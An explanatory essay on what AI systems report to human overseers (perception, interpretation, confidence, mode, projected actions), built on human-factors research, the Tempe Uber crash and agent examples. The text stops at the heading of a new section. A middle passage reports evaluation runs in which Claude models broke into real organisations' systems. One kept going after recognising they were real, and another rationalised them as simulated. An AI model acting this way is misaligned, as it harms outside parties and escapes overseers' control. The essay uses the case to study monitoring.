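# What an AI system should report to its human overseers: perceptions, confidence, capabilities and projected actions

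## The list, where it comes from, and the ideas behind it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system, judges whether it is doing what it should, and steps in when it is not. The overseer rarely sees the work itself. A pilot using autopilot sees instruments, and an engineer supervising a software agent sees a log or a dashboard. Overseers therefore rely on the system to report what it has detected, how sure it is, which mode it is in, how far it has got, and what it will do next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have worked on this problem for about forty years, first in cockpits and control rooms and more recently with robots and AI.

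In April 2022 Mica Endsley, a former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, wrote to the US standards institute NIST about its draft framework for AI. In *Comments on AI Framework*, Endsley (2022) pointed out that the people who oversee an AI system are ultimately responsible for what it does. She then listed what they need to understand about it in one long sentence, which breaks down into nine items. She credited them to a report of the National Academies, the body that advises the US government on science, whose committee she had chaired. That report draws on ideas that she and others had worked out for aircraft long before anyone applied them to AI.

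### Situation awareness

Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perception, which means noticing the relevant things in one's surroundings within a limited space and time. Level 2 is comprehension, which means understanding what those things mean. Level 3 is projection, which means predicting their state in the near future. A driver who sees brake lights ahead has level 1. If she understands that they mark the back of a traffic jam, she has level 2. If she also expects to reach it in six seconds, she has level 3 and still has time to act.

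In a meta-analysis Endsley later found 47 studies, in military and other settings, in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. That is a tally of successes, and it would be worth more next to the number of studies that looked for the link and missed it. Still, the idea that people act better when they know what is going on is not a contentious one. The harder matter is what "what is going on" includes once a machine does part of the work. For an overseer the surroundings now contain the machine, and she has to perceive, understand and project its behaviour as well as the traffic. (AI safety writers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test; here the phrase never has that sense.)

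### Why overseers lose track

People who monitor automation are slower to notice problems than people who do the task by hand, and then take longer to understand them. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes it to poor displays, the difficulty of staying vigilant and avoiding complacency, and the loss of mental engagement that comes with watching instead of doing.

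Better automation does not solve this problem, and probably makes it worse. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over when they must. By "more automation" she means automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, has more authority or handles longer sequences of tasks. An overseer will watch a machine that fails every ten minutes, but if it fails only twice a year, she learns that watching is a waste of time and may be doing something else when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. She added that people's skill at a task fades through lack of use, while the occasions when they need it become harder.

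Endsley offers the conundrum as a summary of some thirty years of research on people and automation, and the work she cites includes accident reviews. One review, covering the major airlines from 1972 to 2013, found 26 accidents in which automation played a part and the pilots had serious trouble understanding what it was doing. Another found that inadequate understanding of the automation and poor transparency of its behaviour were two of the biggest factors in such accidents and incidents. These findings show where automation fails, but neither comes with the number of flights on which it prevented an accident, so they do not show that automation is bad on balance, and Endsley does not claim that they do.

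An overseer who loses track of what a system is doing may not realise it, because people are apparently bad at judging their own awareness. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's objectively measured awareness and how aware they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, and 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Both can be true, since a driver freed from steering can look around more but can also stop paying attention. A driver who cannot tell which is happening will not ask the car for information at the right moment. This seems to be the best argument for a system that reports on itself without being asked.

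These ideas only partly apply to language-model agents, systems in which a language model carries out a long task by using software tools. The conundrum is a summary, not a measured law, and it is worded for a human who can take back manual control, as a pilot or driver can. An agent's overseer often has no manual control to take back, though she can stop the agent, correct it or undo what it did. The problem of noticing and understanding carries over well enough, but reports alone do not solve it. Endsley concedes that a person who relies on the system and looks elsewhere may miss a problem however good the display is, and in her NIST comment she asks separately for mechanisms and training that let people intervene.

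### Transparency, explanation and two kinds of model

"Transparency" has several meanings in writing about AI, including openness about training data, algorithms and the organisation that runs the system. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines it more narrowly, as how well the person in charge of a system can understand and predict it, and divides it into two kinds. Display transparency gives that person a real-time understanding of the system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability covers the logic, process or factors that produced a past action or recommendation.

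Suppose a software company tells an AI agent to delete inactive customer accounts overnight while one engineer keeps watch. At 1:50 a.m., her screen shows that the agent is about to permanently delete the next 500 accounts, which is an example of display transparency. The next morning, a customer complains that their account is missing. The engineer asks why the agent chose that account and gets an answer about login dates. This is an example of explainability, but the answer comes after the account has been deleted.

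The same case shows the difference between a mental model and a situation model. The engineer's mental model is her lasting understanding of how the agent works. She knows that it judges activity by logins, works in batches and tends to retry when a deletion fails. Her situation model is her picture of tonight's run, including which batch the agent has reached and how fresh its data is. The National Academies committee places situation models, which need constant updating, inside mental models, which are more general and change more slowly. The committee wants the machine to have such models too, covering the task, its human teammates, and its own performance and limits. It calls the last of these "self-awareness" and adds in a footnote that the term does not imply any form of consciousness.

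The committee thought that explanations mostly improve the mental model, which helps situation awareness later, while a decision under time pressure depends mainly on what the display shows at that moment. When there is time to read an explanation before acting, both the explanation and the display directly affect the decision. Endsley's slides in *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019) make the same distinction a little more sharply: explainability concerns why and is separate from the system's output, whereas transparency is part of the operator's interface and covers much more than why.

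Machine learning upsets this division of labour. An airline can teach a pilot how an autopilot works and expect the lesson to hold for years. A learned system has no set of rules for an instructor to teach, and its developers may update it every month or even every day, so users' mental models go out of date without their noticing. Endsley and others conclude that people need to get more of their information from the real-time display. The National Academies cite a 2021 paper by Miller for the opposite view, that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system while it acts, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee did not choose between these views but asked for research on which kinds of information people should get at which time. That seems right, since the answer surely differs between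 information that changes every second and information that is settled before the work begins.

### The report and its committee

The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned the report, through its 711th Human Performance Wing, because it was unsure whether existing research could support the design of AI systems that people would have to work with. According to the National Academies, the committee had eleven members, from human factors, cognitive engineering, human-computer interaction, organisational psychology and AI, along with people who knew military operations. It had a "fast-track" schedule of nine months, starting in May 2021, to finish the report. It reviewed the literature, held a two-day virtual workshop at the end of July and did the rest of its work in online meetings. The National Academies released uncorrected proofs of the report, *Human-AI Teaming*, in 2021 and the final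 text in 2022.

The committee's assignment concerned military command across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, where data arrives faster than anyone can read it, although the committee thought many of its points held elsewhere. Its task was to find gaps in research and rank them, so when it writes that overseers need some piece of information, it is usually reporting that several authors have said so and asking someone to test the claim.

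The report also describes the AI of 2021. The committee wrote that machine learning systems generally performed only simple parts of tasks, such as sorting images into categories, and could not reason about cause and effect. That description no longer fits agents that spend hours on a software project, but the case for reporting to an overseer doesn't depend on it. If the automation conundrum holds, overseers need such reports more as systems become more capable.

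### Seven taxonomies in one table

The committee's fullest account of what an overseer needs to know is a table in its fifth chapter. To build it, the committee picked out the key points of seven published taxonomies of transparency and sorted them by level of situation awareness. Some of these taxonomies have quite different starting points.

The best known comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model, which adapts Endsley's three levels to what an interface should show. Level 1 holds the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. At level 2 the operator gets the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account in planning. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those projections are. Endsley's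 levels build on one another, but these need not: an operator in a hurry may do well enough with the proposed action and its expected outcome, and skip the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also warn against taking trust as the measure of success. An operator who learns from a good display that the agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. (Experimenters have since tested displays built on the model.)

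According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Lee and See wrote in 2004 that trust in automation should rest on its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is whether people use the automation as its designer intended, process is whether its algorithm suits the task, and performance covers its reliability, predictability and capability. Lee later proposed that operators should see all of these along with their history.

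*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) lists four kinds of information that a robot should give people. The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it is meant to behave towards people. The task model includes its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model explains the principles by which it makes decisions, and the environment model covers conditions such as terrain, weather, hostility and time limits. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will understand the hovering, but one who believes it is returning to base will think something has broken. Lyons adds a further group for what the robot knows about the human, including who is responsible for which tasks and whether the person is tired or overloaded.

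The other four columns are for Endsley's earlier papers, Sarter and Woods (1995), a review by Wickens and colleagues, and a 2015 US Air Force document.

The rows at level 1 concern the system's status. Three entries cover the evidence the system is working from, namely its state of knowledge, the factors it takes into account and the raw data. In the accompanying text, the National Academies credit Endsley and Wickens with this item and say its purpose is to let people see the system's limits and biases. Current state has entries from five of the seven sources, and some of these entries also mention the mode, a setting that changes what the system will do with the same input. Purpose or goals has three entries, and the row below it, which mixes intentions, process, plans and tasks, has five. Progress has only two. Performance has four if we count Lyons's entry, which is worded as "errors".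 Environmental constraints have one entry, also from Lyons.

The taxonomies in the table agree most at level 2, understandability. Six of the seven include the reasons for the system's behaviour, described as reasoning, decision logic, drivers of action, or how the automation does what it does. Only one cell mentions trade-offs between options. Several entries concern capability, but in different senses. "Capabilities" could describe what a system can do in general, "ability to handle current situations" describes what it can do under present conditions, and "how automation might err" covers the ways it can go wrong. Three entries concern confidence or its inverse, uncertainty.

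Level 3 is predictability. Four taxonomies include the system's planned or future actions. Fewer include the consequences of those actions or the ability to cope with situations that are about to arise, and one cell lists uncertainty about the projections, which is part of the SAT model. Sorting by level involves some judgement here, because Chen and colleagues put proposed actions at their first level and the committee puts planned actions at its third. A row labelled "other" covers the system's track record, for which the committee cites Chen and colleagues and Lee and See, and its general reliability, for which it cites Endsley.

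The last rows concern the team rather than the machine alone. Chen and colleagues, Endsley, Lyons and the Air Force all want the division of goals, roles and tasks to be visible. The relative capabilities of human and machine appear in two taxonomies, as does the effect of one party's tasks on others.

Agreement among the seven taxonomies is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent sources would be. Chen and colleagues built the SAT model on Endsley's theory and Lee's work. The Endsley and Air Force entries on teams match nearly word for word, which is not so surprising since Endsley had been the Air Force's Chief Scientist. Endsley and Lee both sat on the committee that compiled the table. A good part of the overlap reflects a small field whose members read each other's work, though that doesn't make the items wrong.

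The committee found that studies of transparency varied widely in the information they gave people, and it put the value of each specific type at the top of the chapter's research needs. Quandt (2023) goes further in *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, objecting that the report has no theory of what a human-AI team requires beyond a person interacting with a machine, and no model of how the two integrate. In his view, a person at a workstation who follows instructions without knowing that she is contributing to a shared goal is not part of a team. The objection applies to the table's rows on teamwork, which include items such as the division of labour without any argument for choosing them over others. It matters less for the rest of the table, because an overseer with authority to stop a system can use that authority well by knowing enough about the system, without sharing its intentions.

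### Endsley's nine items

Endsley wrote her NIST comment shortly after the report, under the heading of interpretability, which she says the literature generally discusses as display transparency. She offered "some key features", so she did not claim that the list was complete. The first part of the list covers what the AI "thinks is happening": its perceptions of relevant information about the world, its interpretation of data, its projections, and its level of confidence in each of these. The second part covers the AI itself: its state or mode, its ability to perform tasks in the present context, its task status and performance, its projected actions and impact on others, and the sufficiency of its situational representation. A representation is sufficient if it contains what the task requires.

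The part about the world applies the old definition of situation awareness to the machine. Perception, comprehension and projection were levels of a pilot's knowledge, and here they are levels of knowledge that the machine has and must show. The overseer needs to see how the machine understands its situation, because a system that acts sensibly on a false picture of the world is as dangerous as one that makes poor decisions with accurate information, and needs a different correction.

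Endsley attributed the list to the National Academies committee's report, but it matches neither the table nor the shorter list in Research Objective 4-3, which calls for work on human awareness of AI systems. The shorter list has eight items: status, assignments, goals, task status, the validity of the underlying data, confidence levels, ability to perform tasks, and projected actions.

| Item | Committee's table of taxonomies | Research Objective 4-3 | Endsley's NIST list |
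|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptions | Raw data, state of knowledge | Partly, as data validity | Yes |
| Interpretation | No row of its own | No | Yes |
| Projections | Predicted consequences and outcomes | No | Yes |
| Confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State or mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability in the present context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task status and performance | Yes | Task status only | Yes |
| Projected actions and impact on others | Yes, in separate rows | Projected actions only | Yes |
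| Sufficiency of the situational representation | No | No | Yes |
| Goals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assigned tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for behaviour | Yes, in six of seven taxonomies | No | No |

The list oddly omits both goals and reasons, even though reasons are the item on which the taxonomies agree most. Endsley's 2019 slides include the system's current goal and tasking, and the logic that led to its behaviour, under the question of why the system is doing what it is doing. In 2023 she again included goals, along with currently assigned functions, among the things a system must make transparent, and covered reasons separately under explainability. So she seems to have left goals out in 2022 to keep an email short, not because she had changed her mind. Leaving out reasons is easier to defend, if one accepts that they belong to explanation and that an overseer in a hurry has no time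 for them. But the committee's own table includes them among the things that make a running system understandable.

The list adds sufficiency, meaning whether the system is missing data it needs. An earlier form of this idea appears in the 2019 slides, where the first thing people need to understand is what the system knows and does not know about the situation. The committee's research objective includes a related idea, data validity, but that concerns only whether the data the system has is good. A system can have valid data and interpret it correctly, yet still lack the one fact that should stop it from acting.

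### The list applied to one night's work

The invented company's agent started at 01:00, and it is now 01:50. The agent has orders to delete every account inactive for 24 months. A report with one line for each of Endsley's items might read like this.

1. **Perceptions.** Last-login dates read for all 412,000 accounts, from a copy of the database made at 18:00.
2. **Interpretation.** 38,000 accounts show no login for 24 months and count as inactive.
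3. **Projections.** The nightly backup will start at 03:00 and slow the database; a few of these customers may log in before then.
4. **Confidence.** About 97 in 100 of the accounts counted as inactive are truly inactive; about 70 in 100 among the 2,100 that came from a company acquired last year.
5. **State or mode.** Live deletion, not rehearsal; no approval required between batches.
6. **Ability in the present context.** Can delete accounts and can pause; cannot restore an account after deletion.
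7. **Task status and performance.** 10,000 of 38,000 accounts deleted; 12 further attempts failed; at this rate the work ends at 04:10.
8. **Projected actions and impact on others.** Next come the 2,100 accounts from the acquired company; 340 of them own folders that other customers use, and those customers will lose the files.
9. **Sufficiency of the situational representation.** No access to billing records, so a customer who pays by annual invoice and never logs in looks the same as one who has left.

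Lines 1 to 3 would reassure most engineers. Line 4 should make this one uneasy, because three errors in a hundred comes to more than a thousand accounts over the night. Line 8 gives her a reason to pause the agent before the next batch, and line 6 shows why pausing later would be too late. Line 9 shows her that the whole method is unsound. It also undermines line 4, because a confidence estimate based only on login dates ignores the invoices. The weakness of line 9 is that an agent can write it only if it has information that billing records exist and matter.

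The nine lines still don't include the agent's goal. If a tenth line gave the goal as "remove the data of people who are no longer customers", the engineer could see that a paying customer does not belong in the batch, whatever the login date, without waiting for the agent to work out what it lacks. If the line gave the goal as "free up storage", she would learn that the agent was pursuing something other than what the company wanted, which she could not learn directly from the other nine.

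The agent's mode, its inability to restore accounts and its lack of billing records were already true at six in the evening, so the engineer could have read about them then, without hurry, before the company lost any accounts. Only the lines on progress, the next batch and the changing state of the database need to be on a screen at ten to two.

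## What the system perceives and how it interprets it

The first three lines of the deletion agent's report build on each other, so if the login dates are wrong, the count of inactive accounts and the forecast based on it are wrong too. The engineer can check a date against the database in a minute, but checking whether an account is "inactive" takes longer because she has to ask what the company means by the word.

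Most systems that act on the world take in raw data, detect things in it, classify what they detect and predict what will happen next. In Endsley's terms, detection is part of perception, classification is part of comprehension and prediction is part of projection. A system can show its overseer something at each stage, and different errors are visible at each one.

| Stage | What the system can show | What an overseer could catch |
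|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Images, readings or file contents, with their source and time | A blocked sensor, an out-of-date copy, forged data |
| Detection | A mark on each thing found | Something in plain view with no mark on it |
| Classification | A label, and how long it has held | A wrong label, or one that keeps changing |
| Expected course of events | A predicted path or next state | A prediction that does not fit what the thing has done so far |

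The later stages are quicker to read but harder to check. An overseer can read a label in half a second, but if she sees only the label, she has nothing to compare it with. Raw data would let her check everything, but she can't read the output of a dozen sensors at once. Interpretation also depends on the user. In the National Academies committee's example, a weather forecast means flight delays to an air operations officer and stranded supply vehicles to an army officer. The committee saw a significant chance of mismatch between people and AI systems, because they gather information through different sensors and interpret it with different mental models.

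### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system, supervised by an employee behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the data to reconstruct how the system interpreted her, almost tenth by tenth of a second.

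The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report from the same investigation, explains how the software worked. It tracked each object it detected, calculated the object's speed and heading, and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It usually gave the labelled object a goal as well, assuming, for instance, that a vehicle in a traffic lane meant to continue along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions.

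Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
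| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser sensor) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

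Nothing was wrong with the raw data or the detection. The radar picked the woman up when the SUV was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. Classification failed, and it took the prediction down with it. Someone who walks across a road leaves a row of positions that a child could extend with a ruler, but the software set that row aside every time the label changed. It never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. (The software could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it labelled her a pedestrian and went on doing so.)

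Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking in time to avoid her. That version also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on its own.

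The driver learned almost nothing of this. A tablet on the centre console showed the route and the vehicle's movement. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would take harder braking than its limits allowed. By design, it then held off braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and the driver could take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. Uber said it included the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle swerve or brake violently for no reason. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was less than four metres away.

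The evidence that a better display would have saved the woman's life is weak. The driver looked down towards the bottom of the console from about six seconds before impact until about one second before, and her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Changing labels on a tablet would not have helped her while she was looking elsewhere, and even an attentive driver would have had to look away from the road to read them.

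An audible alert might have worked. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had sounded one because it was disengaging, and the driver took the wheel three seconds later. If three seconds is a fair guess at her reaction time, an alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would have come too late. The alert would have needed an earlier trigger, and the best candidate is the software's repeated changes to the object's label. When the label of an object near the road changes several times in a second or two, the system can detect that its classification is unreliable without knowing what the object is.

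Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever it took control, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

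Early alerts have a drawback, because drivers would soon learn to ignore a chime that sounded for every shrub the car could not clearly identify. Still, the crash illustrates a definition that the National Academies committee adopted, under which a team is aware to the degree that each member has the awareness his or her own job requires. The car's computer stored the positions, but they were of no use there to the person who was supposed to act on them.

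### Showing people the inputs behind a suggestion

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested whether people judge a machine's advice better when they see what it is based on. The study had two phases, each with 90 people recruited online. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to go ahead with landing a probe. An "AI Mission Computer" proposed a route down. It was a script with fixed answers, so the experimenters controlled when it was wrong.

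All participants saw six charts describing the proposed route, including its speed and heating. A third of the groups saw only these charts. The others first saw the conditions the computer had used, which were the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. Some of them also had to answer a question about each condition, to make sure they had taken it in. Separately, half of the groups had to mark every chart as good, bad or maybe. In each of ten scenarios, participants decided whether to land, saw the computer's recommendation and then decided again, with no time limit.

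In the first phase the computer was always right. Before they saw its recommendation, people who had not seen the conditions agreed with it in 60 to 85% of scenarios, and people who had seen them agreed in 80 to 95%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0001). The experimenters used this initial agreement as a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness. Final agreement was about 90% in every group. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, which first published this phase, reports that the conditions had no statistically significant effect on final agreement (p = 0.93). People who had not seen the conditions caught up by following the computer, which is a good strategy when the computer is never wrong.

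It stops being one when the computer errs. In the second phase, the computer was right only 60% of the time, so ideal agreement was now 60%. It failed under particular weather conditions, which the participants were not warned about. Initial agreement ranged from 60 to 75% among participants who did not see the conditions and from 55 to 70% among those who did. Neither this difference nor the overall difference in final agreement was significant. In the scenarios where the computer was wrong, however, Srivastava and colleagues found that people who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to accept its advice (p = 0.0006), although they still accepted it roughly 40% of the time.

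Participants who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand in both phases. With the reliable computer, they also reported less frustration and rated their own performance higher, but neither difference was significant with the unreliable one. Marking the charts also tended to increase effort, and it did not significantly increase agreement in either phase. Showing overseers the inputs to a suggestion therefore seems to help them more than making them study the suggestion harder.

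There are good reasons not to put much more weight on the experiment than that. The groups who saw the conditions also learned whether the computer judged those conditions safe, and that judgement was always correct, even in the second phase. Part of their advantage may therefore have come from a reliable second opinion. The participants were novices, and the experimenters had designed the errors so that novices could detect them. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context improves team performance however accurate the AI is, but their tests don't support a claim that broad. Their result is good evidence for showing the weather to someone who has time to look at it, but less so for someone like the driver in Tempe, who had five seconds.

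### A language-model agent's picture is its context

An agent built on a language model perceives its situation through its context, which is the text the model receives each time it produces an output. The context holds the agent's instructions, the parts of files it has opened, the results its tools have returned, and its own earlier notes. A fact can affect what the agent does next only if it is in the context or the model learned it during training.

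A software agent's perceptions are easier to report than a self-driving car's. The software that runs the agent can log every file the agent opens and every result it receives, with the time of each, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the model's description of what it has read. The model's interpretation of that material is harder to report, because it may appear in a plan or in the model's written reasoning, or it may not appear anywhere.

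Suppose the company from the deletion example asks an agent to change how its software calculates tax on invoices. The agent searches the code for the word "tax", finds forty files and opens the twelve that look most relevant. One of the others contains an exemption for charities. The agent tests its change only on the cases it knows about, and the change works in all of them. A log of the twelve files will look reasonable to an overseer who has forgotten the exemption. A list of the twenty-eight files the agent found but didn't open would be more useful to her, and the software running the agent can produce it without the model's help.

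Long jobs can also distort what the system perceives. A model can take in only so much text, so when the record of a job outgrows that limit, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. The summary may shorten "update the invoices, but leave anything before April alone" to "update the invoices", and the agent will then faithfully follow the wrong instruction. The overseer can catch this if she sees the summary beside the original instruction. She should check for missing limits and exceptions, because a summary that drops them still reads well.

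Unstated assumptions are the hardest to catch. In the deletion job, suppose that accounts from the acquired company have a blank login date. The agent assumes those customers have never logged in, but the old company recorded logins in another system. The agent opened the right file and the summary left nothing out, so the mistake won't show up in any log. An overseer can see it only if the agent writes down, before it deletes anything, that it is treating blanks as "never". Overseers might reasonably require any agent to state such assumptions before it does something it can't undo.

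*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on teams of people and agents, adds two reasons for catching an agent's misreadings early. An agent's first intermediate results can commit it to choices that restrict what it does later, so a mistaken reading of a blank field may shape hours of work. Fluent, coherent text can also conceal how little evidence supports it. A person guessing about the blanks might sound hesitant, but an agent's plan may well read the same whether or not the agent guessed.

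### Real organisations taken for simulated ones

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a case in which a model's instructions were false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed.

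The three models involved interpreted their surroundings differently. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. In all four, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system it had entered was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Whether a system is real is a separate question from whether the model is allowed to act on it, and Opus 4.7 did not reach the right conclusion about permission.

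Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its planned action would be unacceptable if the internet it had reached was real. It then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. But a model is always used after its training data was collected, so it would also see an unexpected date on real systems. Mythos 5 never revisited its conclusion, and when outside systems reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the test.

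An internal research model treated real machines as simulated for most of its run. It then noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that this was the newest of the three models and that the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents. Anthropic also judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, a conclusion that suits its interest in how people see its models. It said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

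A report limited to the model's interpretation would have reassured the people running the tests for most of each run, since "attacking simulated targets" is what they expected to see. The more useful line belonged to perception: a connection to an outside machine had succeeded, and the instructions ruled that out. Software can compare a statement in the instructions with a tool's result and raise an alarm when they conflict, whatever the model makes of the conflict. The evidence was already in the transcripts. Anthropic found the first suspicious ones on the day it began its review and had identified all three incidents by the next, but the earliest dated back to April. The company acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped to expose the problem sooner. (Whether a system is in a test or live is also a matter of mode, which has a section of its own.)

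### What the picture lacks

Sufficiency, the last item on Endsley's list, depends on the task. Login dates are enough to count logins, but not to decide who has stopped being a customer. The National Academies committee called for research on AI systems that can cope with missing data. It did not explain the difficult part, which is how a system should discover that data is missing.

A system can easily report a gap when a value it expected is missing, as with a blank field, a failed tool call or a camera covered in mud. The deletion agent's lack of billing records is harder to report because its data has no place for those records, and so looks complete without them.

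One remedy is for people who know the task to list in advance the information the software needs. For the deletion job, they might require payment status, ownership of shared folders and any legal duty to keep the data. If any of these is missing, the software refuses to begin or warns the engineer. Such a list reveals gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only those that the people writing it foresee. Uber's designers, for example, could have included "pedestrian away from a crosswalk" in a list of situations to handle, but did not.

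A system can also lack experience of what is in front of it. Its developers trained it on certain kinds of input, and on other kinds its labels may mean little. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs give each new input a score for how far it lies from the training data. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how features vary together. With two features its square is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

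where z₁ and z₂ are the number of standard deviations by which each feature lies above or below its average, and ρ is the correlation between the features in the training data.

A hypothetical detector measures the length and speed of objects on a road. In its training data, the average length is 1.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the average speed is 3.5 metres a second, with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation is 0.9, because the long objects are mostly moving bicycles and the short ones are mostly people on foot. A cyclist 1.8 metres long who rides at 5.5 metres a second is one standard deviation above average on both features, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is D² = (1 − 1.8 + 1) / 0.19, or about 1. A person pushing the same bicycle at 1.5 metres a second is one standard deviation above average on length and one below on speed, so D² = (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 =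 20. The score is high because the combination is unusual, though neither the length nor the speed is. If the training data followed a bell curve, only about one familiar object in a hundred would score above 9.2, so a threshold of 9.2 would pass the cyclist and flag the person on foot.

Real data is messier, and developers usually apply such scores to features inside a neural network instead of to lengths and speeds. The threshold also produces false alarms. If a car assesses fifty objects a minute, a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred means a false alarm every two minutes, which is the kind of problem Uber was trying to avoid.

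The more basic weakness is that the score covers only what the system measures. The paying customer who never logs in would get the same low score as one who has left. An input can look familiar even when the fact that matters is missing from the data. Something similar can happen inside a neural network, which may never have learned the feature that distinguishes a new kind of object and so represents it as an ordinary example of an old kind. A system can fail to notice what it lacks because it has to check using the same incomplete representation.

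A system that notices something unfamiliar also has to interpret it correctly. Mythos 5 noticed that the date and the security details were not what it expected, and it explained them in a way that allowed the task to continue. An overseer who received only the observation could have concluded otherwise.

### Comparing the two pictures

If a person and an AI system can each misread a situation, it seems natural to compare their readings of it. Lou and colleagues propose doing this at each of Endsley's three levels. For perception, they would compare what the person has noticed with a record of the inputs the system gave weight to. For comprehension, they would compare how each side breaks down the task, including what the system infers about the person's aims. For projection, they introduce the term "projection congruence" for how far the two sides expect similar futures and give similar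 weight to competing objectives. They would also examine how far ahead the system looks, how many alternatives it considers and how often it revises them.

The proposal is conceptual and offers research questions instead of data. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a person's picture usually takes the form of words or a story, while a model's internal state is a very long list of numbers, so someone has to translate between them. Both pictures also change during the work, so comparing them once at the start is not enough.

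A rough version of this comparison is possible now. Before the deletion job begins, the engineer could write down what she thinks should happen to a customer who pays every year but never logs in, and then ask the agent the same question. If she answers "keep" and the agent answers "delete", they have understood the task differently even though they read the same dates. She can find this misunderstanding with one question, provided she thinks of the right customer to ask about.

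Even full agreement would not show that the shared picture is true. In the first phase of the Mars experiment, agreeing with the computer meant being right, but only because the experimenters had made the computer infallible. Lou and colleagues themselves warn that shared awareness can coexist with a real loss of oversight. In Anthropic's tests, the staff and the firm that supplied the machines wrongly believed that the machines had no internet access, and the models started from the same belief because it was in their instructions. Comparing these beliefs at the start would have shown that everyone agreed, so exposing the error required a check that relied on none of them, such as trying the connection before the test began.

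## How sure the system is

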